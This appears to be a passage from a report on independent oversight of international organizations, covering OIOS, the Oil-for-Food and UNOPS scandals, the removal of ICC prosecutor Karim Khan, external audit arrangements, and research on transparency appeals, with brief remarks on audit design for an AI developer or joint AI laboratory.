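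The Security Council had imposed sanctions on Iraq in 1990, and ordinary Iraqis suffered badly under them. Under the program, which ran from 1996 to 2003, Iraq could sell oil if the money went into a UN-controlled account, mainly to pay for food, medicine and other civilian goods. Iraq sold about $64 billion worth. The Council let Saddam Hussein's government choose its own customers and suppliers, and the government used that freedom to demand secret payments from them. A UN office under Benon Sevan, a Cypriot and longtime UN official, ran the program, and a committee of Security Council members oversaw the contracts.

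In April 2004, after months of press reports about corruption, Annan set up an independent inquiry under Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve. Volcker's committee had its own investigators and a budget of more than $30 million. In October 2005 it reported that more than 2,200 companies had been involved in illicit payments to Iraq totaling about $1.8 billion.

The committee also concluded that Sevan had taken nearly $150,000 in return for helping a small trading company get Iraqi oil. Sevan denied it, said the money had come from his aunt, and accused the UN of making him a scapegoat. American prosecutors charged him in 2007, but by then he had returned to Cyprus, and he never stood trial.

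In its first report, in February 2005, Volcker's committee examined OIOS's role. OIOS auditors had produced more than 50 reports on the program, many of them describing poor financial controls and weak supervision of contractors. But OIOS had assigned only a handful of auditors to a program worth billions of dollars a year. They had worked mostly on UN operations in northern Iraq and had not examined the oil and supply contracts through which Iraq collected its kickbacks.

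Part of the reason was that OIOS needed the program's own managers to pay for its audits. In 2002 the auditors proposed a study of the main risks at the program's headquarters, and Sevan's office rejected it, citing the cost. *Funding Arrangements Impede Independence of Internal Auditors* (2006), a study by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the auditing arm of Congress, also found that program heads could decide whether to fund audits, which kept OIOS out of the areas where the largest losses were later discovered.

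The auditors also thought that the contracts were the Security Council's responsibility because its committee approved them. They had a point, since the Council's permanent members checked the contracts mainly for items that Iraq could use in weapons, and they knew that Iraq was smuggling oil to its neighbors outside the program. OIOS could not have stopped them from tolerating the smuggling, but it could have warned the Council about the kickbacks if it had looked for them and if the Council had received its reports.

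The committee also found that Dileep Nair, who led OIOS from 2000 to 2005, had used Oil-for-Food money to pay an assistant who did little work on the program. Nair denied doing anything improper.

The committee found no proof that Annan had helped win a UN contract for a Swiss inspection company that had employed his son, but it criticized him for not looking into the matter properly. Annan called this an exoneration in March 2005, but in September, after a harsher report on how the UN had managed the program, he accepted responsibility for its failures.

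Volcker's committee had money that Sevan did not control and a mandate to investigate whatever it wanted, which let it do what OIOS had been unable to do. It also started only after the program had ended and newspapers had reported the story.

### Managers who could decline an audit

The funding problem affected much of the UN. GAO found that in 2006 OIOS drew money from the regular budget and 12 other sources, and that UN rules made it very hard to move funds between them. If a new risk appeared in one part of the organization after the Assembly had approved the budget, OIOS could not easily send more auditors there.

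The arrangement was worse with the UN's funds and programs, such as the UN Environment Program, which answer to the Secretary-General but have their own governing boards. OIOS had to ask their managers for permission to audit or investigate, then negotiate the terms and the fee. The managers could say no, and GAO found that some had avoided audits by refusing to pay.

GAO was not a neutral party. It works for the Congress of the United States, the UN's largest contributor, and Congress had been demanding tighter oversight for years. But OIOS agreed with GAO's main findings. The State Department agreed that OIOS needed an independent budget, though it did not accept that the number of funding sources was itself a problem.

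Some of the weaknesses were OIOS's own, and more independence would not have fixed them. Its officials complained of having too few people but had no method for working out how many they needed. It had no compulsory training program, and staff outside its investigations division did not have to document that they were free of conflicts of interest.

A single AI developer could quite easily pay its auditors from a central budget, so that the manager of a laboratory or data center could not block an audit by refusing to pay for it.

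### The Procurement Task Force

In January 2006 OIOS set up a temporary unit, the Procurement Task Force, to investigate corruption in UN purchasing. A UN purchasing officer, Alexander Yakovlev, had pleaded guilty in New York the previous August to taking bribes, and the UN had put eight other officials on leave. Robert Appleton, a former American prosecutor who had worked for Volcker, led the task force.

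The task force investigated more aggressively than OIOS had before. By the autumn of 2007, it had reported ten significant cases of fraud and corruption in contracts worth more than $610 million. OIOS put the losses at roughly $25 million.

The investigators' best-known case was against Sanjaya Bahel, an Indian official who had led one of the UN's purchasing sections. They found that he had helped a friend's business partners win UN contracts and had received cheap Manhattan real estate in return. The UN waived his immunity, and in 2007 a federal jury convicted him of bribery and fraud. He was one of the few UN officials to go to prison as a result of an internal investigation. Bahel denied the charges and argued on appeal that the UN had never properly waived his immunity, but the court rejected his appeal in 2011.

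The task force depended on the General Assembly for money, and some member states turned against it. The most prominent critics, Russia and Singapore, each had a particular interest in its work. A New York jury had convicted a Russian diplomat, who chaired the Assembly's budget advisory committee, of laundering money from Yakovlev's bribes. The task force had investigated Andrew Toh, a Singaporean who was one of the UN's most senior managers, and Singapore complained that the investigators had denied him due process.

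The complaint had some substance. Toh spent more than a year on leave while the investigators examined his conduct and finances. He denied wrongdoing, and the inquiry ended without a finding that he had taken bribes. UN staff at the time had few of the protections of a criminal defendant, yet the investigators' reports could end their careers. A government can want both to protect a citizen from unfair treatment and to get rid of an inconvenient investigator, and outsiders could not easily tell which motive was stronger.

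The Assembly let the task force's funding run out at the end of 2008. OIOS had set it up as a temporary unit and planned to move its cases to the permanent Investigations Division, so Russia and Singapore were not solely responsible for its closure. The division struggled to replace it. Most of the task force's investigators left, and in January 2010 the Associated Press reported that the UN had sharply cut back its corruption inquiries and shelved several major cases.

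Member states shut down the task force without anyone overruling its findings or ordering it to drop a case. They only had to stop funding the team, which had become unpopular, and its expertise was lost when the staff left.

### Inga-Britt Ahlenius accuses Ban Ki-moon

Inga-Britt Ahlenius, who had run Sweden's national audit office before leading OIOS from 2005 to 2010, wanted to keep at least Appleton. She chose him as the permanent director of investigations, but Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon's office refused to approve the appointment. The dispute lasted more than a year, and the post still had not been permanently filled when she left.

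In July 2010, at the end of her term, Ahlenius sent Ban a 50-page memorandum, which soon reached the *Washington Post*. She accused him of undermining OIOS by blocking her choice of staff and trying to set up a separate investigative unit under his control, and called his actions "not only deplorable, but seriously reprehensible." She also wrote that the Secretariat was in decay and lacked transparency and accountability.

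Ban's aides rejected this. His chief of staff, Vijay Nambiar, said that Ahlenius had left out or misrepresented important facts. Ban's office said that he respected OIOS's operational independence, but that she still had to follow the UN's normal hiring rules. Those rules required her to consider women for senior posts, and she had put forward only men. His office also held her responsible for many of the vacancies she complained about.

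Ban was trying to appoint more women and could hardly exempt one department, and the head of an oversight office should follow the rules she enforces. But the director of investigations may one day have to investigate the Secretary-General's closest colleagues. If the Secretary-General's office can reject candidates for that job, it can influence investigations without interfering in any single one, which is a problem whether or not Ban intended it.

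The 1994 resolution did not settle the matter. The US mission to the UN had also complained that OIOS could not make the final decision on its most senior hires, according to GAO's *UN Internal Oversight* (2011). Ahlenius could not choose the person who would run the cases she decided to open.

In July 2011, ten months after Carman Lapointe of Canada took over OIOS from Ahlenius, 62 of the office's 327 posts were empty. A quarter of the posts in the Investigations Division were vacant, as were 30 percent of those for investigating peacekeeping missions. The UN's external auditors found that the shortage had kept OIOS from finishing its planned audits. By July Lapointe had hired 82 people, and in August she filled two directors' posts that had been vacant for more than a year. This suggests that OIOS could fill at least some of its vacancies, but it doesn't show whether Ahlenius or Ban's office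 had been the main obstacle to filling them.

### What the Audit Advisory Committee changed

Volcker had recommended an independent board to supervise the UN's auditors. In February 2006 the General Assembly instead created a weaker body, the Independent Audit Advisory Committee, which advises the Assembly on OIOS's plans and budget but cannot give orders. The committee began work in 2008 with five members appointed by the Assembly.

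The committee reduced one obvious conflict of interest. OIOS audits the UN's management department, which used to review OIOS's budget request without any independent check. The committee now compares OIOS's request with the Secretary-General's proposal and tells the Assembly what it thinks OIOS needs. GAO reported that the committee does not automatically side with OIOS and has sometimes found its resources excessive, which makes the committee's support more credible. In 2009, for instance, the committee concluded that OIOS had overestimated its workload by ignoring the safeguards that departments already had in place.

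It could do much less about the funds and programs. In 2003 the Assembly had confirmed that these bodies could decide on their own oversight arrangements, and in May 2011 the UN's lawyers advised that OIOS needed their consent. Several large ones, including the UN Development Program and the UN Children's Fund, have their own oversight offices. Others pay OIOS a negotiated fee. The committee can comment on those fees but has no authority to settle them with the governing bodies. OIOS told GAO that six smaller institutions, including the United Nations University, had given it no money for audits, even though it was responsible for auditing their finances.

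OIOS officials said that the shortage of money from some of its clients had not impeded their audits, because they had learned to concentrate on the biggest risks. But OIOS relies on its clients for money, which gives its officials a reason to say they can manage.

The share of OIOS's money that comes from outside the UN's regular and peacekeeping budgets has grown since GAO first raised the issue. The UN calls this money "extrabudgetary," and it includes payments from the funds and programs. The first two rows below use GAO's figures and each cover two years. The last row covers one year and comes from the Independent Audit Advisory Committee's *Internal oversight* (2025).

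| Period | OIOS's total resources | Extrabudgetary part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2007 | $81.1 million | $8.1 million | 10 percent |
| 2010–2011 | $105.5 million | $18.0 million | 17 percent |
| 2026, as proposed | $75.8 million | $15.0 million | 20 percent |

The figures show that the Assembly has not moved OIOS onto a budget that only it controls. They don't separate out any money that a manager could still refuse to pay, and the office may have taken on more outside work.

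### The office under the UN's budget cuts

The proposal for 2026 gave OIOS 292 posts, the same as in 2025 but 35 fewer than in 2011. Total proposed funding was 4 percent higher than the year before. The increase was all for peacekeeping, while the regular budget portion fell slightly to $26.3 million. The committee endorsed the proposal, which predated the large cuts the Secretary-General proposed across the UN in late 2025. In December the Assembly adopted a regular budget of $3.45 billion, well below his original request, so OIOS's final resources may be smaller than the committee expected.

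Even the original plan left work undone. OIOS expected to open about 569 investigations in 2026. It thought it could complete 96 of the 131 that the regular budget would pay for. It also planned 62 audits and 11 evaluations. In 2024 it had planned 68 audits, finished 45 and carried the rest into 2025. The auditors aim to cover high risks every three years and medium ones every five, and they estimated that they needed five more posts to do this. Instead of asking for the posts, OIOS planned to fill vacancies, narrow some audits and share work between teams.

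An office that cannot finish every case must decide which ones can wait. It would normally make sense to postpone a complicated investigation of a senior official, which takes many months, and close several simple cases in that time. This would protect the UN's leaders even if no one pressured the investigators. The committee has pushed OIOS to show more clearly how its work plan matches the organization's most serious risks, which would at least make such choices visible.

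The General Assembly reviews OIOS's mandate about every five years, and the most recent schedule set the next review for its 2024–25 session. In earlier reviews, it reaffirmed the office's independence and widened access to its reports, but each time it left the office under the Secretary-General's authority.

### The prosecutor in The Hague

OIOS's most consequential recent case concerned a leader outside the UN, Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC). The court tries people for war crimes and similar offenses. It is independent of the UN, and its 125 member states govern it through an Assembly of States Parties, which dismissed Khan in July 2026 after an OIOS investigation.

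The court's own watchdog handled the case first, after two colleagues of a woman in Khan's office reported in May 2024 that he had behaved improperly towards her. It closed the case after five days because the woman did not want to file a complaint. She feared retaliation, according to Associated Press' *Judges say ICC prosecutor in sexual misconduct inquiry can potentially resume work* (2026). The Associated Press made the allegations public that October. The president of the Assembly of States Parties then sought an outside investigation, although she acknowledged that the court's own watchdog was competent to investigate. OIOS took the case. Khan stepped aside in May 2025, and a second woman came forward in August.

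Khan had no power over OIOS's budget or staff, so its investigators were much freer than they would have been when investigating a UN official. In December 2025 they delivered a confidential report, a copy of which the Associated Press obtained. The investigators described evidence of "nonconsensual sexual contact" with the woman at Khan's office, at his home and on official trips.

Khan denied any sexual contact with her, consensual or otherwise. He also argued that the investigation had cleared him, saying in an interview reported by Anews' *ICC chief prosecutor says he is ‘exonerated’ in alleged misconduct probe* (2026) that none of OIOS's 137 findings described inappropriate conduct. This was less of an exoneration than it sounded, because OIOS's job was to collect the facts, while others decided whether they amounted to misconduct.

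Khan gained a better argument in March 2026, when three judges selected by the assembly's side unanimously advised that the findings did not establish misconduct. The judges, who had gone through more than 5,000 pages of evidence, criticized OIOS for not saying which witnesses it believed and for leaving contradictions in the accounts unresolved. But they also wrote that several disputed facts had to be settled before anyone could properly characterize what had happened.

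OIOS had interviewed the witnesses but did not have to rule on the charge. The judges who had to assess it worked from OIOS's file. They also applied the criminal standard of proof, beyond a reasonable doubt, which is demanding for a workplace case. The UN's appeals tribunal requires a lower standard, "clear and convincing" evidence, before a staff member loses a job for misconduct. Under that standard, the same file might have led to different advice.

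The judges' opinion was not binding. On June 8 the assembly's 21-member executive committee, the Bureau, suspended Khan and referred him for disciplinary proceedings. It had found serious misconduct and a serious breach of duty, according to documents described in ABC News' *A sexual misconduct probe against ICC's chief prosecutor says he engaged in* (2026). Swissinfo's *Dismissal of ICC prosecutor further weakens the court* describes the breach as an improper sexual relationship. If so, this may explain why the Bureau and the judges differed, since a relationship with a subordinate can violate a prosecutor's duties even without proof that she did not consent.

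On July 24 the full assembly removed Khan. Removing a prosecutor takes an absolute majority of the members, or 63 votes. The assembly's president announced that 82 states had voted in favor, according to Xinhua's *ICC Prosecutor Karim Khan removed from office over alleged sexual misconduct* (2026), and Prospect's *Donald Trump versus the ICC* (2026) reported that 13 voted against.

Khan's lawyers called the process unlawful and unfair. He complained that officials had invented the rules as they went along and that a few countries wanted a particular result. His complaint about the rules is partly true, because the court had never disciplined a prosecutor and had to write new procedures during the case. His complaint about the countries is harder to judge. Khan had requested an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, and the United States had put sanctions on Khan and was campaigning against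 the court. Israel and the United States are not members of the court, so they had no vote, but they could press governments that did. Khan's accuser told CNN shortly before the vote that she had hesitated to come forward because she believed in the court's work and feared damaging it.

The assembly's decision went further than anything that followed OIOS's report on Lubbers. In both cases OIOS had found evidence against a powerful man, and legal advisers doubted that it was sufficient. Annan could end the Lubbers case alone, whereas Khan's future depended on 125 governments, which could disagree with their advisers only by a majority and in a recorded decision. Requiring a majority protected the investigation from any single superior, but it let diplomats, some with strong views on Khan's prosecutions, decide a question of fact that the investigators and judges had left open.

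Khan's lawyer announced a legal challenge. Meanwhile, the assembly has begun looking for his successor and plans to hold the election in December 2027, according to Europa Press' *La Asamblea de Estados Parte inicia el proceso para elegir al nuevo* (2026). From February 2027, people will be able to report alleged misconduct by any candidate through a confidential channel, before the winner has the power to retaliate.

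## Who audits the accounts from outside, and what do those auditors miss?

Unlike OIOS's auditors, the external auditors who examine the UN's accounts every year don't work for the UN, so no UN manager can promote them, dismiss them or leave their posts empty. The UN borrows them from national audit offices, while the World Bank and the IMF hire private accounting firms.

### National auditors at the UN

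The General Assembly set up the UN Board of Auditors in 1946. Its three members are the heads of supreme audit institutions, who bring staff from their own offices. Since 2002, members have served non-consecutive six-year terms, according to the United Nations' *Appointment of a member of the Board of Auditors* (2021). The terms are staggered, so the Assembly replaces one member every two years.

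France holds the chair in 2026. On July 1, Indonesia's audit office took over China's seat, joining the audit offices of France and Brazil, according to *Indonesia Officially Begins Its Mandate* from the Indonesian broadcaster RRI. France's term ends in June 2028, Brazil's in June 2030 and Indonesia's in June 2032.

The three members of the UN Board of Auditors divide the UN's bodies among themselves and rotate them from time to time, with the consent of the General Assembly's budget advisory committee. All three share responsibility for every report, according to the Board's *United Nations Organizations Audited*. France leads the audits of peacekeeping and the refugee agency, and Brazil leads those of the pension fund and UNICEF. China led the audit of UN headquarters until June 2026, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members and Organizations Audited*. Specialized agencies choose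 their own auditors, usually from national audit offices. India's audit office, for example, audits the World Health Organization and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

### Private firms at the World Bank and the IMF

The World Bank's board hires an accounting firm for five years and can renew the contract once. Another firm then normally has to take over, as Deloitte did from KPMG in fiscal year 2014. A committee of eight executive directors recommends the firm, follows its work and limits what other services the firm may sell to the Bank. Without such limits, a firm could earn more from consulting for management than from the audit.

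The IMF also hires its audit firm for five years, with a maximum of two terms in a row, but the audit committee that oversees the firm's work consists of three outside experts in accounting and finance, whom the executive directors select for three-year terms. These experts never voted on the loans in the accounts, whereas the directors on the World Bank's committee did and so have some reason to hope that the loans look sound.

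### The auditors at CERN

Plans for a joint AI laboratory often cite CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, where about 25 member states share equipment that none would have built alone. CERN's auditing is closer to the UN's than to the World Bank's. Under the financial protocol attached to its 1953 convention, the CERN Council, in which each member state has one vote, appoints auditors for three years. In practice, it chooses the national audit office of a member state. But the Council can reappoint the same auditors, so they have more reason to please it than the UN's auditors have to please the Assembly.

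Under the protocol, the auditors' main task is to certify that CERN's spending conformed to its budget. That is useful, but the Council learns little from it about what an unfinished machine will cost. In 2001 CERN's managers admitted that the Large Hadron Collider, then under construction, would cost hundreds of millions of Swiss francs more than planned. The Council called in an outside committee under Robert Aymar, a physicist who had run large fusion projects, and the committee criticized CERN's cost controls. Aymar became CERN's director-general in 2004, a move that the rules for the World Bank's Inspection Panel would have forbidden. A joint AI laboratory that copied CERN's arrangement would get reliable accounts, but it would need other people to judge whether its technical plans made sense and, even more so, whether its systems were safe.

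### What does a clean opinion certify?

A financial audit ends with the auditors' opinion on the accounts. The best result is an unqualified, or "clean," opinion, in which the auditors conclude that the accounts "present fairly, in all material respects," the organization's finances. UNOPS's *Report on the implementation of the recommendations* (2025) repeats this standard wording. An error is material if it is large enough to affect the decisions of someone relying on the accounts. Auditors test samples of transactions instead of checking every one, so a clean opinion does not rule out small frauds or well-hidden large ones.

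A clean opinion also does not mean that the agency spent its money sensibly. Suppose the head of an agency lends $50 million of its money to a friend without checking the friend's business, and the friend stops repaying it. If the accounts show the loan and reduce its value by the amount the agency expects to lose, they are accurate, and the auditors can give a clean opinion.

The auditors can qualify their opinion if the accounts are wrong in some important respect, or reject the accounts if they are wrong throughout. If the accounts are right but contain something readers should not overlook, the auditors can add a paragraph called an "emphasis of matter," which leaves the opinion clean.

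A performance audit examines whether an organization spent its money well. De Montchalin (2026), who heads the French audit court and chairs the Board, says the Board's duties cover both the accounts and the quality of management. The Board therefore publishes a long report with each opinion, in which it can criticize how managers choose contractors or run projects. The private firms that audit the World Bank and the IMF mainly examine the accounts and the controls that keep them accurate. The evaluation offices assess whether a loan achieved anything.

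### One auditor for all the members

Under the UN's financial rules, only the Board of Auditors carries out the external audit. This "single audit principle" keeps individual member states from sending their own auditors. A government that wants to know what happened to its money can read the Board's report and question managers at meetings of the governing body. The General Assembly's budget advisory committee can also ask the Board for a special examination.

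If each of the UN's 193 members could send auditors, UN managers would spend much of the year answering them. States with large audit offices would learn the most and could use audits to harass programs they disliked. The IFC made a similar argument in *Jam* against allowing lawsuits in one member's courts.

Large donors have never been entirely happy with this. In 2003 the European Union negotiated the right to send "verification missions", which closely resemble audits, to UN projects it pays for. The EU's Court of Auditors has since complained that some UN bodies let its staff view documents but don't give them copies.

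The principle would appeal to a single AI developer because fewer people would see its secrets. But a government that suspected the official auditors of overlooking a hidden project would have no right to look for itself, so it might trust the organization less.

### How UNOPS lost its money

The UN Office for Project Services (UNOPS) builds infrastructure and buys supplies for other UN bodies and for governments. It is funded by the fees it charges them, and its reserves grew from $159 million in 2017 to $360 million in 2021. KPMG's *Third-party review of effectiveness of the UNOPS oversight mechanisms* (2022) attributes part of the growth to UNOPS spending too little on its own staff and systems. UNOPS commissioned the review at the request of its 36-state Executive Board. KPMG conducted nearly 100 interviews and read emails and minutes, but it did not carry out a forensic investigation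 or see OIOS's report on the case.

Grete Faremo, a former Norwegian politician who took over UNOPS in 2014, and her deputy, Vitaly Vanshelboim, wanted to turn the agency into an investor. In 2016 the Executive Board approved a fund that would put some of the agency's reserves into early-stage projects. The program became known as S3i. Consultants drew up investment rules for it that KPMG considered professional, but UNOPS adopted them only after it had made its main investments.

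Vanshelboim looked for partners and presented the deals to a review committee. He sat on the committee, which had no investment specialists, and every other member except Faremo reported to him. Once Faremo had approved a deal, Vanshelboim signed the contract. Committee members raised concerns, including the lack of collateral and the reliance on one partner, but they considered their role advisory. Staff told KPMG that people feared for their careers if they challenged the leadership.

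UNOPS put $8.8 million into a Mexican wind farm in August 2018. In March 2019 it decided to lend another $30 million for housing and renewable energy, and paid out the full amount soon after signing the contracts, instead of in stages as the work progressed. It later lent a further $20 million for housing in Pakistan. All these loans went to companies linked to one British businessman, David Kendrick. An ocean-awareness campaign associated with his family received $3.3 million in grants.

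UNOPS had publicly committed to 1.3 million homes in seven countries. One of its finance chiefs later told a UN tribunal that "not even a single house was built," according to *Former UN official awaits extradition to US on bribery charge* (Lynch, 2025).

### Who warned, and when?

KPMG's chronology shows that several watchdogs noticed parts of the problem years before the public did.

| Date | Who | What they did |
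|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | UNOPS's internal auditors | Told Faremo and Vanshelboim that the ocean campaign had spent grant money on dealings with related parties |
| March 2019 | OIOS | Passed an anonymous complaint about the loans to UNOPS's internal investigators. Nobody opened a case |
| July 2020 | UNOPS's internal investigators | Opened a case after a second complaint |
| July 2020 | Board of Auditors | Gave a clean opinion on the 2019 accounts, but noted in its long report that UNOPS had invested "without any formal governance structure or framework" |
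| July 2021 | Board of Auditors | Gave a clean opinion on the 2020 accounts, with an emphasis of matter about $22.2 million in expected losses. Its long report noted that a single group was behind all seven investments |
| August and October 2021 | UNOPS's internal investigators | Finished their investigations |
| December 2021 | UN leadership | Put Vanshelboim on leave after an OIOS investigation |
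| July 2022 | Board of Auditors | Gave a clean opinion on the 2021 accounts, with an emphasis of matter. Expected losses had reached $39 million |

The best chance to save the money came in March 2019, when the anonymous complaint arrived before UNOPS had approved the largest loans. The complaint correctly described a single partner, no competition and weak checks. UNOPS's own investigators had no authority to investigate Vanshelboim because of his rank. OIOS had that authority and acknowledged it in an email to them, but said it could do nothing without evidence. Yet finding evidence is an investigator's job, and investigators could have checked the pattern described in the complaint against UNOPS's own files.

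The internal investigators faced constraints even after they opened a case. In September 2020 they hired an outside audit firm, then paused its work because a loan repayment was coming due. In January 2021, after complaints to Faremo about the investigations, they learned that their communications had to go through the general counsel's office.

The Board of Auditors could not have prevented the losses, because it examines a year's accounts only after the year has ended. By July 2020, when it reported on 2019, UNOPS had already paid out the last $20 million. But the auditors had by then identified the central failure, nearly two years before the scandal became public. They mentioned it in the long report but did not add an emphasis of matter to that year's opinion, so anyone who read only the opinion would have missed it. Their opinions were probably correct about the accounts, because UNOPS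 recorded the expected losses as it recognized them.

The Executive Board had the clearest opportunity to act on the auditors' report. UNOPS had told the Board for its June 2020 meeting that all investments had "strict oversight requirements in place within established investing frameworks." The following month, the auditors reported that there had been no formal framework. These statements contradicted each other, and the member states could have demanded to know which was wrong. Instead, according to KPMG, Faremo's annual report for the June 2022 session mentioned that the Board had approved a reserve for further S3i investments during the year.

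KPMG partly excuses the Executive Board's members because they had little time for oversight and learned about S3i mostly from management. UNOPS had an audit committee that might have pointed them to the warning, but Faremo appointed the committee's members and it advised her instead of the Board.

Most member states showed little sign of alarm about the case until outsiders publicized it. In April 2022 the news site Devex reported that the UN was investigating the loss of tens of millions of dollars, and Mukesh Kapila, a former UN official, wrote about the case on his blog. OIOS had already investigated Faremo's deputy by then, so the press did not start the inquiry. Faremo resigned on May 8, accepting responsibility for failures on her watch, according to Devex's *Donors demand accountability in UNOPS scandal*.

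### Where discipline and recovery stand

The UN dismissed Vanshelboim in January 2023. In October 2024 its disputes tribunal upheld an order that he repay $58.8 million. The tribunal found that he had received at least $3.1 million in undisclosed benefits from Kendrick and his businesses, according to an Associated Press report in Your Valley, *UN tribunal orders ex-official to repay $58.8 million lost in bad deals*. The benefits included a Mercedes, interest-free loans and a $1.2 million tennis sponsorship for his son.

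Vanshelboim says that the investments were a corporate decision and that the UN caused the losses by withdrawing from the projects. He appealed, and in October 2025 the appeals judges referred the case to their full bench, according to *Outcome of Judgments rendered by the United Nations Appeals Tribunal* (2025).

American prosecutors accuse Vanshelboim of taking at least $2 million in bribes. Spanish police arrested him in March 2025, and Spain's High Court ordered his extradition that October (Reuters, *Spanish court orders ex-UN official extradited to US in bribery case*, 2025). The court allowed extradition on only two of the five charges, the law firm Willkie (2025) noted, and he could still appeal. When the Spanish court ruled, nobody had charged Faremo. The UN tribunal had criticized her "extraordinary deferral" to Vanshelboim and written that it might make her liable for some of the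 losses.

Lynch reports that the UN put its total loss at about $63 million and had recovered just over $6 million by October 2025. UNOPS's Executive Board has agreed to pay for efforts to recover the money and pursue criminal cases until the end of 2027. The Board hears about progress in closed sessions, according to UNOPS's *Management response to the comments in the Report of the Advisory Committee*, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the effort is worth its cost.

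UNOPS has also changed its rules to give its internal auditors direct access to the Executive Board, although they still report to the head of the agency. UNOPS reported in its *Comprehensive response plan in response to the recommendations* (2024) that by November 2024 it had completed 36 of 43 reforms that outside reviewers had recommended. But Chris Lu, a former American ambassador who worked on the case, told Lynch in October 2025 that comprehensive corrective measures were still missing.

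### What an implementation rate leaves out

In 2025 UNOPS received its thirteenth clean audit opinion in a row, which it presented as evidence of its "unwavering commitment to transparency, accountability and sound financial management." During that run, the auditors gave UNOPS a clean opinion for every year of the S3i affair.

UNOPS also reported that it had implemented 20 of the Board of Auditors' 31 open recommendations. The Board's 2025 report recorded this as a rate of 65 percent, up from 58 percent a year earlier. The Board then issued 23 new recommendations, which left UNOPS with 34 open, three more than it started with.

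A percentage also gives every recommendation the same weight. Three of the 34 concern the recovery of the missing S3i millions, and UNOPS does not expect to finish them before late 2027. Another is for better checks on supplies in storage. UNOPS collected evidence for that one, including photographs of storerooms and signed stock counts, and has asked the auditors to close it.

As with the IMF's action plans, the rate also doesn't show how much changed. The auditors asked UNOPS to reconsider a rule that lets it carry forward 33 percent of certain balances. UNOPS added further justification for the 33 percent to its guidance and asked for the recommendation to be closed. The figure may well be reasonable, but the recommendation could count as implemented even if the figure stays the same.

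An earlier case at UNOPS was more costly. In 2018 the UN's Joint Inspection Unit criticized the weak mandate of the audit committee that Faremo appointed. UNOPS named three new members and merged the committee with another body, and the Executive Board treated the unit's recommendation as implemented. KPMG later concluded that these changes had not resolved all the problems. The committee still answered to Faremo while UNOPS made the loans.

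### Independent of whom?

UN managers have little leverage over the heads of national audit offices who serve on the Board of Auditors. These officials cannot serve two consecutive terms, so they can't win a renewal by going easy on management, and their careers continue at home.

But their independence is also most doubtful at home. China's National Audit Office, which led the audit of UN headquarters until this year, is part of the Chinese government and answers to the premier. France's audit court has much stronger legal protection, but de Montchalin was France's budget minister before she took charge of it. The court leads the audit of UN peacekeeping, and French diplomats led the peacekeeping department continuously from 1997 into the 2020s. None of this shows that anyone softened an audit, and one government would find it hard to suppress a finding alone because all three members share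 responsibility for each report. The risk is greatest when several powerful governments want to keep the same embarrassing fact quiet.

A private firm has no government to protect, but it does have a reason to please the organization that decides whether to renew its contract. The two-term limit helps mainly in the second term, when renewal is no longer possible. Commercial auditors also miss large frauds. Ernst & Young gave the German payments company Wirecard clean opinions for years before it emerged in 2020 that €1.9 billion of the company's cash probably did not exist.

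The UN's model is better for checking management, mainly because its auditors can criticize how an organization works as well as how it keeps its books. A firm hired only to examine the accounts would have had less reason to report that UNOPS was investing without a framework. A private firm might be more willing than the UN's auditors to report a problem that embarrassed a powerful member state, but only if the problem affected the accounts.

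## Does independent oversight measurably change how these organizations behave?

The UN's auditors reported that UNOPS was investing without proper rules, and the agency's member states did little about it. One case can't show whether oversight usually fails, especially since people mostly hear about oversight after something goes wrong. Researchers have therefore compared thousands of projects and hundreds of complaints. Their best evidence suggests that outside scrutiny improves projects if somebody independent can enforce it. The effect of complaint mechanisms is much harder to measure.

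### Transparency rules with and without an appeal

Honig, Lall and Parks (2023), in *When Does Transparency Improve Institutional Performance?*, studied whether aid projects turn out better when the public has a right to request documents about them. They collected ratings of about 20,000 projects that 12 aid agencies, including the World Bank, had financed between 1956 and 2016, and put them on a scale from 1 (highly unsatisfactory) to 6 (highly satisfactory). Agency staff or independent evaluators had rated how far each project met its goals and how economically it used its resources.

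All 12 agencies eventually let people request documents, but only nine let them appeal a refusal to a body independent of the agency's staff. At development banks, this body is usually a panel of outside experts that can reverse the refusal. Within its narrow field, such a panel has more power than the Inspection Panel or the CAO.

The agencies introduced these rules in different years, so the researchers could compare how ratings changed at an agency after it adopted a rule with how they changed over the same period at agencies that had not.

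Adopting any kind of document policy was associated with an average rise in project ratings of only 0.02 points, which could easily be due to chance. Ratings were 0.29 points higher when the policy included an independent appeal, equivalent to 29 of every 100 projects moving up a full grade. Ratings were slightly lower with a policy that had no appeal than with no policy, though that difference could also be due to chance.

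Few people appeal. The World Bank decided 71 appeals between 2010 and mid-2019, only ten of them before the project had ended, so the appeals can't have fixed many projects directly. The researchers think staff work more carefully because they know someone may later ask for the files. They describe an activist in the Turkish city of Bartın who asked for information about a disaster recovery project and lost two appeals because the Bank had no such records. A Bank employee told the researchers that the request had still left colleagues "all frightened," and that they paid closer attention to the rules afterwards.

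Other results fit this explanation. After an appeal in a country, new World Bank projects there tended to get better ratings, and staff tended to spend a larger share of the budget on preparing and supervising them. The link was stronger when the appeal succeeded. Having an appeals process also brought more benefit in countries with a free press and active civic groups, and almost none where the rule of law was already strong.

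The number of projects makes the main estimate look more certain than it is. Agencies, not individual projects, adopted the rules, so the estimate depends on the histories of 12 agencies. Four of the nine appeals processes started between 2010 and 2012, all at development banks, which may have been making other improvements at the time. But the result held when the researchers left out the World Bank, which had financed about half of the projects. They also found no improvement from another feature of strong transparency rules, a presumption that documents are public unless there is a good reason to withhold them. This makes it less likely that an appeals process was just a sign of a more open agency.

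Staff who fear scrutiny might also rate their own projects more favorably. To check for this, Honig and colleagues repeated the analysis twice, once using only ratings from periods when an agency had an independent evaluation unit, and once using other researchers' measure of how well World Bank projects had done. Both checks supported the main result. But the correlation between the other researchers' measure and the official ratings was only 0.43, where 1 would be perfect agreement, so a project's rating can depend on who rates it.

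The researchers' last check gave much larger estimates, between 0.59 and 0.94 points. They used the transparency laws of a development bank's main shareholders (or, for a national agency, of neighboring countries or trading partners) to predict whether the institution would adopt an appeals process. This works only if those laws affect projects in no other way. But governments that pass such laws at home may also press a development bank to choose and supervise its projects better. The estimates would then include the effect of that pressure, so the smaller estimate is safer.

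### Do complaints change later lending?

There is no equally broad study of complaint mechanisms. The closest is political scientist Mark Buntaine's *Accountability in Global Governance* (2015), which used the Inspection Panel as a test case. It found that monitoring by campaign groups changed what the World Bank lent for when that monitoring helped powerful states oversee the Bank. Campaigners can find out what is happening in a village but can't punish the Bank themselves. A complaint can bring what they find to the large shareholders, which have the power to punish the Bank but have trouble seeing what it does.

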